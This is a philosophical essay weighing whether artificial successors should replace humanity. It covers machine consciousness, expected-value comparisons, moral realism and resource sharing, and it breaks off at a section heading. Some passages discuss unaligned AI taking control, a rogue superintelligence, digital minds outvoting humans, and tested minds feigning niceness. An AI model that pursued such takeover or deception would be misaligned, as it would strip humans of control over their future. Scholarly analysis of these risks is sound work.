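In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect that no conscious beings would be left to experience the future. Deep Blue played chess well without enjoying a win, and giving it pleasure and pain would not have made it play better. They suspect that a superintelligence could also do all its work without consciousness. If it began without consciousness, it would have no reason to acquire it, and if it began conscious, it might remove whatever parts of its consciousness it did not need. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness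 at well below 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still.

They admit that these figures are guesses. Deep Blue shows that one difficult task can be done without feeling, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a mind that must cope with anything may need feeling. Their better argument is that they know of no law by which current training methods produce minds that care about others. A company that trains an AI to finish tasks gets an AI that finishes tasks, but whether it is also kind depends on details that nobody understands well.

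This reply to the charge of chauvinism works if Yudkowsky and Soares are right in their prediction. They don't dispute Shiller's view that kind, happy artificial minds would be valuable, but they don't expect building superintelligence quickly to produce such minds. If a developer did produce a superintelligence that cared about conscious beings and treated people well, they would have little to object to, whereas Panickssery would still not want it to replace her family.

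### Christiano's simulated civilisation

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI unaligned if it had its own aims instead of trying to do what its operators wanted, and he wanted to know whether people could ever be glad to see it achieve those aims. He thought this might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time, because few people were working on it and the answer might soon be needed.

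Christiano separated the question of whether an AI should have control from the question of whether it can suffer. A pig can suffer, so people should not be cruel to it, but nobody concludes that pigs should decide what happens to the galaxy. An AI might likewise deserve protection without deserving control, and Christiano worried that sympathy could lead people to confuse the two. He also distrusted the comparison between AI systems and children. Companies build AI systems to do useful work, so he thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space, pursuing some strange version of profit. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay on his argument written partly with language models, points out that the comparison with a corporation is also imperfect, because corporations have no experiences and operate under laws that a state can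 enforce.

To show that an unaligned successor could be acceptable, Christiano described one that nobody could build today:

1. People simulate the Earth on a computer and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
2. They observe how its members behave, and check whether they are "nice".
3. If so, they show them the real world and hand over control.

The simulated people would be less advanced than us but could think much faster, and no ecological disaster could harm them. Christiano thought they might therefore have a better chance than we do of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. By "nice" he meant roughly that they would hand control to a civilisation they had simulated if the alternative were a serious risk of extinction. They would also have to be selective, because if they handed control to anyone at all, our choosing them would amount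 to choosing a successor at random.

The golden rule gives one reason to make such an offer, since we would want it in their position. Christiano also suggested a self-interested reason: we might be living in a simulation, and whoever runs it might be watching to see whether we are generous. Few people will think that a good enough reason to give away a planet. The procedure also has a more obvious moral problem, because evolution produces hunger, disease and predation, and a simulation detailed enough to produce people might produce that suffering too. The simulated people might also realise that someone was testing them and pretend to be nice.

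Still, the example supports Christiano's main point. Many readers would rather leave the universe to these people than leave it empty, even though they would be neither human nor obedient. They would have evolved, as we did, and so would probably share some of our values. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky gives an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of sharing our need for novelty, and a low chance of having a sense of humour. He gives a paperclip maximiser only a medium chance of something like pleasure and pain, and a low chance of sharing our need for novelty. Today's language models fit neither description, because they did not evolve but learn from an enormous amount of writing by humans, who did.

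Christiano concluded that we should prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could still decide to hand over the future after more thought, but they could not take it back from an unaligned one. He regarded building a good successor as a plausible Plan B in case alignment proves too hard.

### What anyone can tell about machine consciousness

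Alexander, Yudkowsky and Faggella all want to know whether a successor would be conscious. Asking it would not help much, because a language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, and it could produce such descriptions whether or not it had any feelings.

In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with a large group of colleagues, proposed assessing AI systems for consciousness by how they work instead of what they say. They listed 14 indicators, features that at least one of several leading scientific theories associates with being conscious. Some theories require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Another requires the system to keep track of its own attention. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. The group thought that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate,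 but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They set out the method again in 2025.

The method can show that a system has the features a theory requires, but not that the theory is true. It also assumes that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. Suppose someone thinks this assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that, if it is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that one of the listed theories is right. Even a machine with every indicator would then have only a 30 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.6) of being conscious, plus any chance that it is conscious for a reason the theories miss.

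One of the theories, global workspace theory, is the subject of a July 2026 paper on language models by Gurnee and colleagues, published on the research site Transformer Circuits. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all those processes. A driver chatting to a passenger may steer without thinking about it, but once she notices a siren she can brake, mention it and remember it afterwards.

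Language models are a good place to look for a workspace, because researchers can change the numbers inside a model and see what happens to its answers, which they can hardly do with a living brain. The layers of a typical model all read from and add to a shared store of information, but global workspace theory also requires limited room, so that only some information gets in. Good evidence of such a workspace should count as evidence that the model is conscious for someone who accepts the theory, but it won't persuade someone who thinks consciousness needs a body. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes between having information available for speech and reasoning and there being something it feels like to have it. A workspace explains the availability much more directly than the feeling. Finding a workspace in one of today's models would also tell us little about a superintelligence that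 worked differently.

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that no such evidence could be enough. He thinks feeling depends on a central nervous system, which connects a mind to the physical world. Nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system, he argues, because it has to grow. When people are afraid, their hearts race, their pupils widen and blood moves to their muscles, and Stewart thinks an AI could only imitate this. He adds that a being that cannot feel pain cannot fully understand why causing it is wrong, so its ethics would be unreliable. It might act lovingly as a strategy and stop as soon as its calculations changed. He compares it to a psychopath who has learned to imitate empathy.

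Stewart supports his claim with an argument rather than experimental evidence. He is right that human feelings involve the whole body and took more than 3 billion years to evolve, but this does not show that feelings could not arise in another way. Feathers also took a very long time to evolve, and aeroplanes fly without them. Stewart's supporters can reply that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. Nobody knows whether feeling is more like flying, which a machine can do, or like a storm, which a computer can only represent. People paralysed from the neck down still report fear and love although they have lost much of the bodily reaction, which suggests that the reaction is not essential. However, they still have living brains, so their reports do not show that a machine could feel.

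If Stewart is right, no computer could host Shiller's happy silicon minds or anything else that would meet Faggella's requirements. A machine containing lab-grown nerve tissue might still qualify. Stewart's point about ethics is more widely useful, because a successor that can't feel would be a worrying guardian for any creature that can suffer. But the ability to feel doesn't guarantee decency, as human tyrants have shown.

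### How doubt about consciousness changes the case for replacement

If a human life is worth 1 and a conscious artificial life is worth 3, as in the earlier comparison, replacement has the higher expected value only if the probability that successors feel nothing is below two thirds.

This assumes that every conscious successor has a good life, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. The last column of the table shows the case in which conscious successors have only a 50 per cent chance of living well and otherwise have lives worth nothing, perhaps because they repeat the same moment for ever.

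| Probability that successors feel nothing | Expected value if all conscious lives are good | Expected value if conscious lives have a 50% chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Someone who thinks there is a one-half probability that successors would feel nothing should favour replacement on the figures in the middle column and oppose it on those in the last. With both doubts included, replacement is better only if that probability is below one third.

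A successionist can reply that an artificial mind might feel much more than we do. If its life were worth 100 and a human life 1, replacement would have the higher expected value even with a 98 per cent chance that the artificial mind felt nothing, since 100 × 0.02 = 2. Like Druggan's, this argument depends on a number that nobody has measured.

The averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. If successors all work in the same way, probably either all of them feel or none do. If the two possibilities are equally likely, full replacement has an even chance of producing a value of 3 or 0. Dividing the resources equally between humans and artificial minds has a lower expected value, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 instead of 1.5, but it guarantees at least 0.5. A person who strictly maximises expected value should still choose full replacement. Most people would not bet everything they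 own on a coin toss, even at good odds, and they have more reason to refuse when all future experience is at stake.

### Successors as insurance

The comparison changes if humanity is going to die out anyway. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that people should prepare artificial successors in case something like runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic kills everyone. They regard human extinction as a tragedy. But once it has happened, a world without successors would have a human value of 0, so on the figures above, even successors with a 95 per cent chance of feeling nothing would be an improvement.

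Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, raises the concern that the effort put into creating successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. That depends on how likely the plan is to work. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and a successor's life has an expected value of 0.6, where a human life counts as 1. A plan that is certain to work is then worth 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 of a human future. Spending the same money to halve the risk is worth 0.005, so prevention is better if the plan would fail more than one time in six. Prevention also saves everyone alive at the time, which this calculation leaves out. Erler accepts, though, that people cannot be sure of avoiding every catastrophe, and that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst.

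The insurance is weakest against a catastrophe that AI itself causes. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors, if ready in time, might hold back a rogue superintelligence. Erler points out that such a network could presumably also stop the superintelligence from killing humanity, so humanity would need no successors. If the network were not ready, the successors would survive only if the rogue system left them alone, and it might have a use for their computers.

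Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system could itself be an acceptable successor. Erler finds this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the system is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a way its makers did not foresee, such as by giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner. Nobody would have designed it to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

Successors might continue our own mental lives without being conscious. Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as enough of their memories, beliefs and desires carry on, each connected to earlier ones. If a machine can have memories and beliefs without feeling anything, you might survive as an unconscious machine, even after humanity goes extinct. And if knowledge, achievement or getting what you want is good for you even when you feel nothing, surviving this way might be good for you.

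Erler thinks this is coherent but not persuasive. He asks how many people would want to live extra years unaware of anything, like a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, making progress in science and culture with no one aware of it. He doubts that such a world would have much value. People who value achievement for its own sake may disagree, but they would have to accept that a proof is worth having even if nobody ever understands it.

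He therefore suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI. If successors were conscious and continued the lives of particular people, he would call the extinction "benign", because the species would disappear while its members survived. Developers would need a way to test for consciousness before relying on such a plan, and they would risk creating minds that suffer.

That risk matters more for the insurance than the risk of unconsciousness, because a successor can be worse than nothing only if it can feel. Suppose the successors have a 50 per cent chance of feeling nothing, a 20 per cent chance of flourishing, with each life worth 3, and a 30 per cent chance of suffering, with each life worth −3. The expected value of each life is then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which is worse than an empty world, and no human would be left to switch them off.

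## Whether a basic value needs a further justification

Comparing flourishing successors with suffering ones assumes that flourishing is good and suffering is bad. Shiller and those who hold the total view also assume this without deriving it from anything deeper. Yet Shiller looks for an irreplaceable quality that would justify people's attachment to their species, finds none, and treats the attachment as a source of bias. Defenders of humanity can reasonably ask why their basic value needs a further justification if his does not.

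### Where derivations stop

Any reason can be questioned in turn, as the child questioned the rule about the cat's tail. Philosophers call this the regress of justification. A chain of reasons can go on forever, return to a claim it has already used, or stop at a claim that nothing further supports. Nobody can complete an endless chain, and a small enough circle would let people prove anything, so most arguments about value stop at such a claim.

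Impartial theories also rest on values that have no further justification. Sidgwick held that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that this principle gives no guidance without an account of what is good for individuals. An impartial utilitarian therefore needs at least two starting points, impartiality and something like "well-being is good". Adding human survival makes the list longer, which is a drawback if simpler theories are better, but the other starting points aren't derived from anything further either.

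The claim that human survival matters is not derived from anything more basic, and neither is "Nobody should step on the cracks in the pavement." That doesn't make them equally good starting points, so people need some way of choosing between claims that nothing further supports.

### Sidgwick's axioms

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2017), in *Justification*, contrast foundationalism with reflective equilibrium, a method they associate with the philosopher John Rawls. In foundationalism, which they compare with Descartes's approach to knowledge, a philosopher looks for a self-evident first principle that can support all other moral judgements.

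Sidgwick looked for self-evident axioms, which he required to be clear and precise, to seem self-evident even after careful reflection, to be consistent with one another, and to be accepted by other competent judges. Reflection was meant to separate what is self-evident from what people merely feel strongly or have always heard. His principle of impartial benevolence mentions no particular person, nation or species, so it does not favour any of them.

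"Humanity should survive" does badly on these tests. It is unclear who counts as human, and well-informed people such as Lenman and Benatar reject the claim. It also names one species. A defender can remove the name by saying that every kind of rational being has a reason to preserve its own kind. But then a superintelligence has an equally good reason to preserve its own, and the principle doesn't settle whose survival should take priority.

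Sidgwick wanted an impartial result, but his method seems to supply reasons for egoism as well as for utilitarianism, as Andes (2019) explains in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*. Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it. If the principle that each person should pursue their own good can pass as self-evident, partiality alone cannot disqualify attachment to humanity. Competent judges also disagree about what is self-evident. Sidgwick said it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally, but Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality.

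Crisp tests a principle by comparing two options that differ in only one respect. If two acts would produce the same injustice but one would also produce more happiness, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is some reason to choose the happier one. He is less confident when the only difference is whether he or an innocent stranger does better. He thinks the first choice depends on value, while the second depends only on who gets the benefit.

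We can apply the same test to human survival by imagining two futures that are equally happy, just and rich in art and friendship, one with human beings and the other with artificial minds. Many people would still choose the human future, but they could hardly claim that everyone who was indifferent was unreasonable. Frick's supporters would say that the human future has more value because humanity is valuable in itself, but that is the claim being tested. So human survival does not qualify as an axiom by Sidgwick's standards. Few principles may qualify. Crisp thinks philosophers disagree so widely that each should suspend judgement about their own position.

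### Reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, no belief has to be self-evident. People start with the judgements they are most confident about, whether general or particular, and adjust them until they fit together. For example, a man who believes promises must always be kept breaks a lunch date to drive an injured neighbour to hospital. He is sure he did right, so he changes his principle to allow for emergencies. A month later he thinks he can skip a dull funeral he had promised to attend. This time he decides the principle is sound, so he goes to the funeral.

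Someone using this method can start from the judgement that it would be a terrible loss if people freely chose to die out and machines carried on. Shiller invites readers to reason this way about his own premises. A reader who is surer that humanity should continue than that the Future Beneficence Principle is true may reject the principle, while a successionist who is surer of the principle may give up the judgement about humanity.

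Critics think the method is too forgiving because it lets both of them keep what they were surest of. Crisp, who remembers the philosopher Joseph Raz calling it "unreflective equilibrium", rejects it, especially when people use it without asking how evolution and culture produced their starting beliefs. A slave owner could have adjusted his opinions until they fitted together and still have kept his slaves. But the method lets people consider the history of their beliefs. An owner who learned that his views about slaves had spread because they were profitable would have to ask whether he could still trust them.

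### Whether a superintelligence would know better

When two people still disagree after careful reflection, whether one of them must be wrong depends on what makes a moral claim true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about what matters. Moral realism is this view applied to morality. Anti-realists think that truths about value depend on such attitudes. On one anti-realist view, I have a reason to do something if I would still judge that I had one after reaching reflective equilibrium. People can still be mistaken on this view. For example, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that belief on reflection.

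Moral realism is the basis of an argument for trusting a superintelligence with humanity's future:

1. Some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks.
2. Greater intelligence makes it easier to discover truths.
3. A superintelligence would therefore know the moral truths better than people do.
4. A mind that knows what is right tends to do it.
5. People should therefore let a superintelligence decide what happens, including whether humanity continues.

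The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the fourth step. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might understand ethics better than any philosopher and use this knowledge only to predict and manipulate people. The thesis is therefore compatible with realism.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting that a machine can become more intelligent without its goals improving. Yudkowsky argues that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A machine that overestimates a bridge's strength will find out when the bridge collapses, but a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may never have an experience that shows it should have a different goal.

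A moral realist's better objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that it concerns what is possible rather than what is likely, so it does not show that a superintelligence trained on human writing would be indifferent to morality. A realist can also object that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill in pursuing goals, and that a mind that saw how bad agony was and didn't care would be irrational. This objection is weaker because such a mind could still be very good at designing weapons.

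The conclusion goes too far even if the other four steps are right. A mind that knew the moral truth could explain it to people without governing them. If it said that humanity should end, people could check this only against their own moral judgements, because a mistaken or dishonest mind might say the same thing. The moral truth might be that humanity should continue, so a successionist who appeals to what a superintelligence would discover is guessing what it would find.

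### If values depend on those who hold them

Anti-realists do not think humans could appeal to a standard beyond everyone's attitudes. Williams, too, denied that there was a cosmic point of view from which to judge his benevolent aliens. Yudkowsky has written that a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils are doing different things without disagreeing about anything. A reader quotes the remark in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a page of comments on Carlsmith's essay. If Yudkowsky is right, a person who fails to convince the paperclip machine that humans should survive has not lost an argument with it.

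Anti-realism offers a reply to the charge that people are wrong about their place in the universe, but it gives no special support to valuing the species. Druggan's values are human values too, and if he would still put a greater mind first after full reflection, then on Street's kind of view he is not mistaken. Neither is the parent who puts a child first. Kahane thinks strict impartiality is very hard to defend on such a view, because moral truth then depends partly on the sentiments that lead people to reject impartiality. This helps to defend love and loyalty in general, but whether a particular person's loyalties include the whole species depends on that person.

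Anti-realism also need not imply that nothing would matter once everyone who values things had died. Street says that nothing was valuable before life began, but people can have attitudes now to times when they will not exist. A woman who leaves money to protect a wood wants the trees to stand after her death, whether or not anyone is there to want it. People today can likewise want there to be human beings, or happy minds of any kind, in the year 3000.

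### Street's argument from evolution

Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. People in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. If we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's children was sometimes called for. Street believes selection acted on feelings and impulses that humans share with other animals, and that these later influenced the judgements people put into words. She admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about them.

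If Street is right about the influence of evolution on our values, realists have to explain how that influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, she says, relying on values that evolution gave us is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection could not correct our course, because it tests some of our values against others, and evolution has influenced them all.

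Realists can say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they had to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not this feeling matched an independent truth.

A realist might also suggest that moral insight is a by-product of other abilities, as the ability to do astrophysics must be. Street replies that such a specialised capacity is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. If it developed from a simpler grasp of moral truth, the realist still has to explain where that simpler grasp came from.

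Street concludes that realism is false, but she does not conclude that parents have no reason to feed their children. In her view, a value that evolution produced can still give people good reasons if it survives reflection. Anyone who cites her argument about where values come from to dismiss love of humanity is therefore ignoring her account of what makes values valid.

### Attachment to the species, pleasure and impartiality

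A successionist who remains a realist might still use evolution to discredit some values and keep others, but attachment to the species is not an obvious target. Natural selection favours traits that help individuals and their relatives to reproduce, and most biologists reject the old idea that animals act for the good of their species. Evolution therefore explains a parent's preference for their own child much better than it explains concern for the whole species. That concern may be family feeling that religion and history have extended to strangers. This origin would make it somewhat suspect, but concern for everyone who suffers may have developed in the same way.

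Beliefs about pain and pleasure are the easiest to explain by evolution. Street points out that an animal that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. Kahane concludes that if an evolutionary origin discredits a moral belief, we also have to give up the belief that suffering is bad. Shiller's case would then fail, because he could no longer claim that happier artificial minds would have better lives than ours.

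Realists can answer that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, not by consulting an inherited belief. Street's counterexample is that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be odd to insist that he still had a reason to stop it. She infers that pain is bad because we mind it, so its badness depends on an attitude. Many realists could accept this and say that once a creature minds its pain, the pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it. This position is plausible and gives the badness of pain an advantage over the value of the species, which people do not experience as directly. It supports taking an artificial mind's suffering seriously, but it does not follow that people should create such minds or that only experience matters.

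Impartiality may be easier to defend than partiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that one way of defending objective ethics against Street also resolves Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. Evolution can explain why people favour themselves and their families. It less easily explains why people believe in impartial benevolence, since anyone who cared as much for strangers' children as for their own would probably leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people discovered this principle by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but people can also use it to discover truths that never helped anyone to survive.

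One argument draws on Sidgwick's answer to Darwin. Darwin had suggested that if humans lived like bees, mothers would think it right to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick accepted that this might cast doubt on common-sense rules, but not on a principle as abstract as utilitarianism.

Crisp objects that egoism can be defended against evolutionary debunking in the same way. Natural selection would favour a mixture of self-interest and care for relatives, so evolution does not explain pure egoism any better than pure impartiality. A belief can also be both useful and justified, as our ancestors' grasp of simple arithmetic must have been. The wish for humanity to last for ever had no more survival value than impartial benevolence, so the lack of an evolutionary explanation cannot show that one is rational and the other a bias. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite leading Jewish, Christian,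 Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers as evidence that people converge on universal benevolence. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly teach kindness within particular roles and relationships, which is very different from utilitarianism.

Kahane's objection is more damaging. He argues that even if impartial benevolence survives, it is useless without beliefs about what is good for individuals, which are the beliefs evolution explains best. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that if every theory of well-being has this problem, it doesn't weaken any of them relative to the others. Kahane compares them to cult members who discover that they were brainwashed into admiring their leader, then go back to arguing about which of his qualities makes him so great.

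He adds that the theories most likely to survive are strange, such as the view that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. Successionists who rejected every value that evolution might explain could end up wanting a galaxy full of contemplating machines and not caring whether they suffered. If they insist that suffering is obviously bad, they are trusting a strong conviction even though evolution might explain it, and defenders of humanity may do the same.

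Even if impartial benevolence were beyond doubt, it would not settle the argument about succession. It implies that the interests of humans and conscious machines count equally once they exist, but it leaves open whether there is a reason to create happy machines. Sidgwick and Narveson would have disagreed about whether there is a reason to create happy people.

### Carlsmith on distrusting other people

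Some people want humans to survive mainly because they think the future will go well only if human values guide it. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith discusses a fundamental mistrust of Nature that he calls "deep atheism". Yudkowsky extends this mistrust to artificial minds but trusts humans more. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what justifies this exception for humans.

Yudkowsky's fear that one missing value could ruin the future depends on a powerful mind pursuing its goals to extremes. In that case, small differences between people's values could also matter a great deal. Classical utilitarians count both happiness and suffering, while strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, but both want to cure painful diseases. They disagree about whether an empty galaxy is better than one containing 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Both score the empty galaxy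 at 0, but classical utilitarians score the inhabited one at 999 and negative utilitarians score it at −1. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would create as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians would leave nothing alive. Carlsmith also has friends who approve of the endlessly repeated perfect experience that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

If only a mind with exactly my values can be trusted with the future, I have to fear nearly everyone. Carlsmith adds that I should then fear even my own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change what I value. He does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do much better with such power than a paperclip maximiser would, and that several of the argument's assumptions are questionable. One could avoid the conclusion by predicting that humans would agree after enough reflection, but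 he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

One commenter on the essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Another replied that in ordinary life people care about one another and want many of the same things, and that the worry applies to anyone who becomes dictator of the universe, including a human.

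So distrust of unfamiliar values is not a reason to favor the human species in particular. At its most extreme, it would lead a person to trust only themselves as they are now. But a father may think that his grown-up children have terrible political opinions, and would never give them absolute power, yet still want them to live and have children. Someone who values humanity only as a carrier of their own values should prefer a machine that agrees with them to descendants who do not. A person who takes human survival as an axiom therefore has to mean something like valuing human beings themselves, which includes wanting there to be people in the year 3000 even if their opinions would horrify us.

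### How an axiom of human survival could fail

People who take human survival as an axiom do not have to derive it, but they may still find it a bad axiom, for example because it contradicts their other beliefs. "Humanity must survive no matter what" conflicts with a belief in reproductive freedom. A more modest axiom is that there is always some reason for humanity to continue, though other reasons can outweigh it. Its defenders should be able to say at least roughly which reasons outweigh it.

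Consistency also requires treating similar cases alike, and this helps to answer the objection that a racist could take the survival of one race as an axiom. There is nothing wrong with regretting that a small people and its way of life may disappear. Wanting a group to survive becomes racist when it means counting other people's interests for less, or stopping members of the group from marrying outsiders. A defender of humanity can likewise want humans to continue without claiming that pain matters less in a machine that feels it. They should also accept that conscious machines, once they exist, may want their own kind to continue.

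Defenders of the axiom also have to specify its scope. If only people with unmodified genes count as human, the axiom excludes a child cured of an inherited disease by gene editing. If anyone descended from us in Hanson's sense counts, it may include the successors it was supposed to keep out. Defenders also need to say whether the survival of a few thousand people in a nature reserve would be enough, and whom the axiom binds. If every rational being must accept it, it needs something like Sidgwick's self-evidence, which it lacks. If it binds only those who share the attachment, it is much easier to defend but gives Druggan no reason to change his mind. Defenders would then have to rely on people's rights to stop him from risking other people's lives.

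Finally, the axiom should fit people's considered judgements and explain some that other principles don't. The best test is to imagine in detail that everyone freely stops having children, the last generation is content and well cared for, and happy artificial minds carry on. Someone whose regret disappears on imagining this probably cared about the welfare of living people and doesn't need the axiom. Someone else might still feel that the world had lost something no successor could replace. If that judgement survives learning how evolution and culture may have produced it, the person has good grounds for keeping the axiom, but those grounds don't oblige anyone else to adopt it.

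## Whether humans and superintelligent minds must compete for the same future

Wanting humanity to continue is a reason to oppose anything that would end it, but not in itself a reason to oppose superintelligent minds. Humans and those minds must compete only if they need the same thing and cannot share it. They could divide energy and raw materials, but sharing the power to decide what happens seems harder. In the autumn of 2026, AI executives and writers argued publicly about who should hold that power.

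### One star in a hundred billion

Shulman and Bostrom argue that a very unequal division of resources could serve both populations extremely well. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries (digital minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being), and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed what people own today. The table shows these estimates as scores and uses zeros as a simplification.

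| Policy | Score on the total view | Score from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | About 0 | 100 |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100 | 0 |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 99.99 | 90 |

Suppose that if the two sides don't share, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning. The expected score from fighting is about 50 by either standard, so both sides should prefer to share. Fighting would be better for humans only if their chance of winning were above 90 per cent, and for the other side only if its chance were above 99.99 per cent.

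Humans could manage with much less than 0.01 per cent. Our galaxy has about 10^11 stars, so that share would come to ten million of them, and humanity has never used more than one. Let *V* be the value of a galaxy that artificial minds have to themselves, and let human survival add a further value of *w* × *V*. Reserving one star system costs one part in 10^11. Even if the well-being of the humans who live there counts for nothing, sharing is better whenever

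(1 − 10^−11)*V* + *wV* > *V*, or *w* > 10^−11.

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that human survival is worth a thousandth of the galaxy should set *w* at 10^−6, which is 100,000 times what would be given up. Unlike Druggan's calculation, this one does not rely on an absurdly small probability.

A strict maximiser still objects, because he measures a loss by its absolute size, just as a doctor who has saved a thousand patients has as much reason to save the next one. In the earlier comparison, 10 billion humans had a total well-being of 10 billion units, and artificial minds using the same resources had 30 billion. Reserving a star system for humans therefore loses 20 billion units in every generation, however many other stars there are. Shulman and Bostrom agree that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, people should hand everything to super-beneficiaries once they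 exist, and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful.

The maximiser is consistent, but people who share Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things need not follow him.

Timing is a more practical difficulty. A superintelligence would start on Earth, and the nearest other star is more than four light years away, so reserving the whole solar system for humans would at first leave the new minds with nothing. But the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The minds could build elsewhere in the solar system and leave the Earth to humans, as long as they did not shade or overheat it. Avoiding the Earth might inconvenience them more than losing its share of sunlight.

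### Why a promised share might not last

Superintelligent minds might not spare humans even if doing so took few resources. Torres calls the hope that humans could live on beside more powerful digital beings the "coexistence view", and finds it totally implausible. Torres argues that such beings would have no reason to keep people who were useless to them and in the way. The arithmetic suggests that humans would hardly be in the way, but indifference could still be enough to destroy them. Road builders destroy ants' nests because they do not care about ants, not because they are short of land. Humans would be safe only if the more powerful beings wanted to keep them, or had something to lose by not doing so.

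A bargain struck in advance may not secure humans a share of the future. If a superintelligence were certain to win a struggle, it would no longer gain by sharing. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills.

Shulman and Bostrom consider this the greater challenge, and they show that digital minds could overwhelm humans without breaking any promise. Suppose a government pays the same basic income to every citizen, human or digital, and the digital population doubles each month. If it starts at 1,000, it passes today's human population after 23 months, since 1,000 × 2^23 is about 8.4 billion. The payment then has to fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. Digital voters would also have a large enough majority to rewrite tax and property laws.

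Rules that limit how fast digital minds can multiply, or how many votes their copies get, might look like discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans in similar circumstances. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would limit births, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Such rules pass the test because they apply to anyone with these abilities. But they would only partly protect humans, since a billion digital minds that were not copies of one another could still claim a billion votes.

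A further safeguard would be to design most digital minds to want to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to how societies already support groups with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The digital minds would consent, but only because someone had designed them to. Many people would be uneasy about engineering an embryo to respect its elders, even though parents teach their children to do so. One answer is that every designer has to give a mind some desires, and choosing them at random would not make it any freer, but this answer fails if looking after humans makes the minds miserable.

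On this account, valuing human survival conflicts with building a superintelligence before anybody knows how to make this kind of safeguard last, but not with superintelligence itself.

### The dispute over handover

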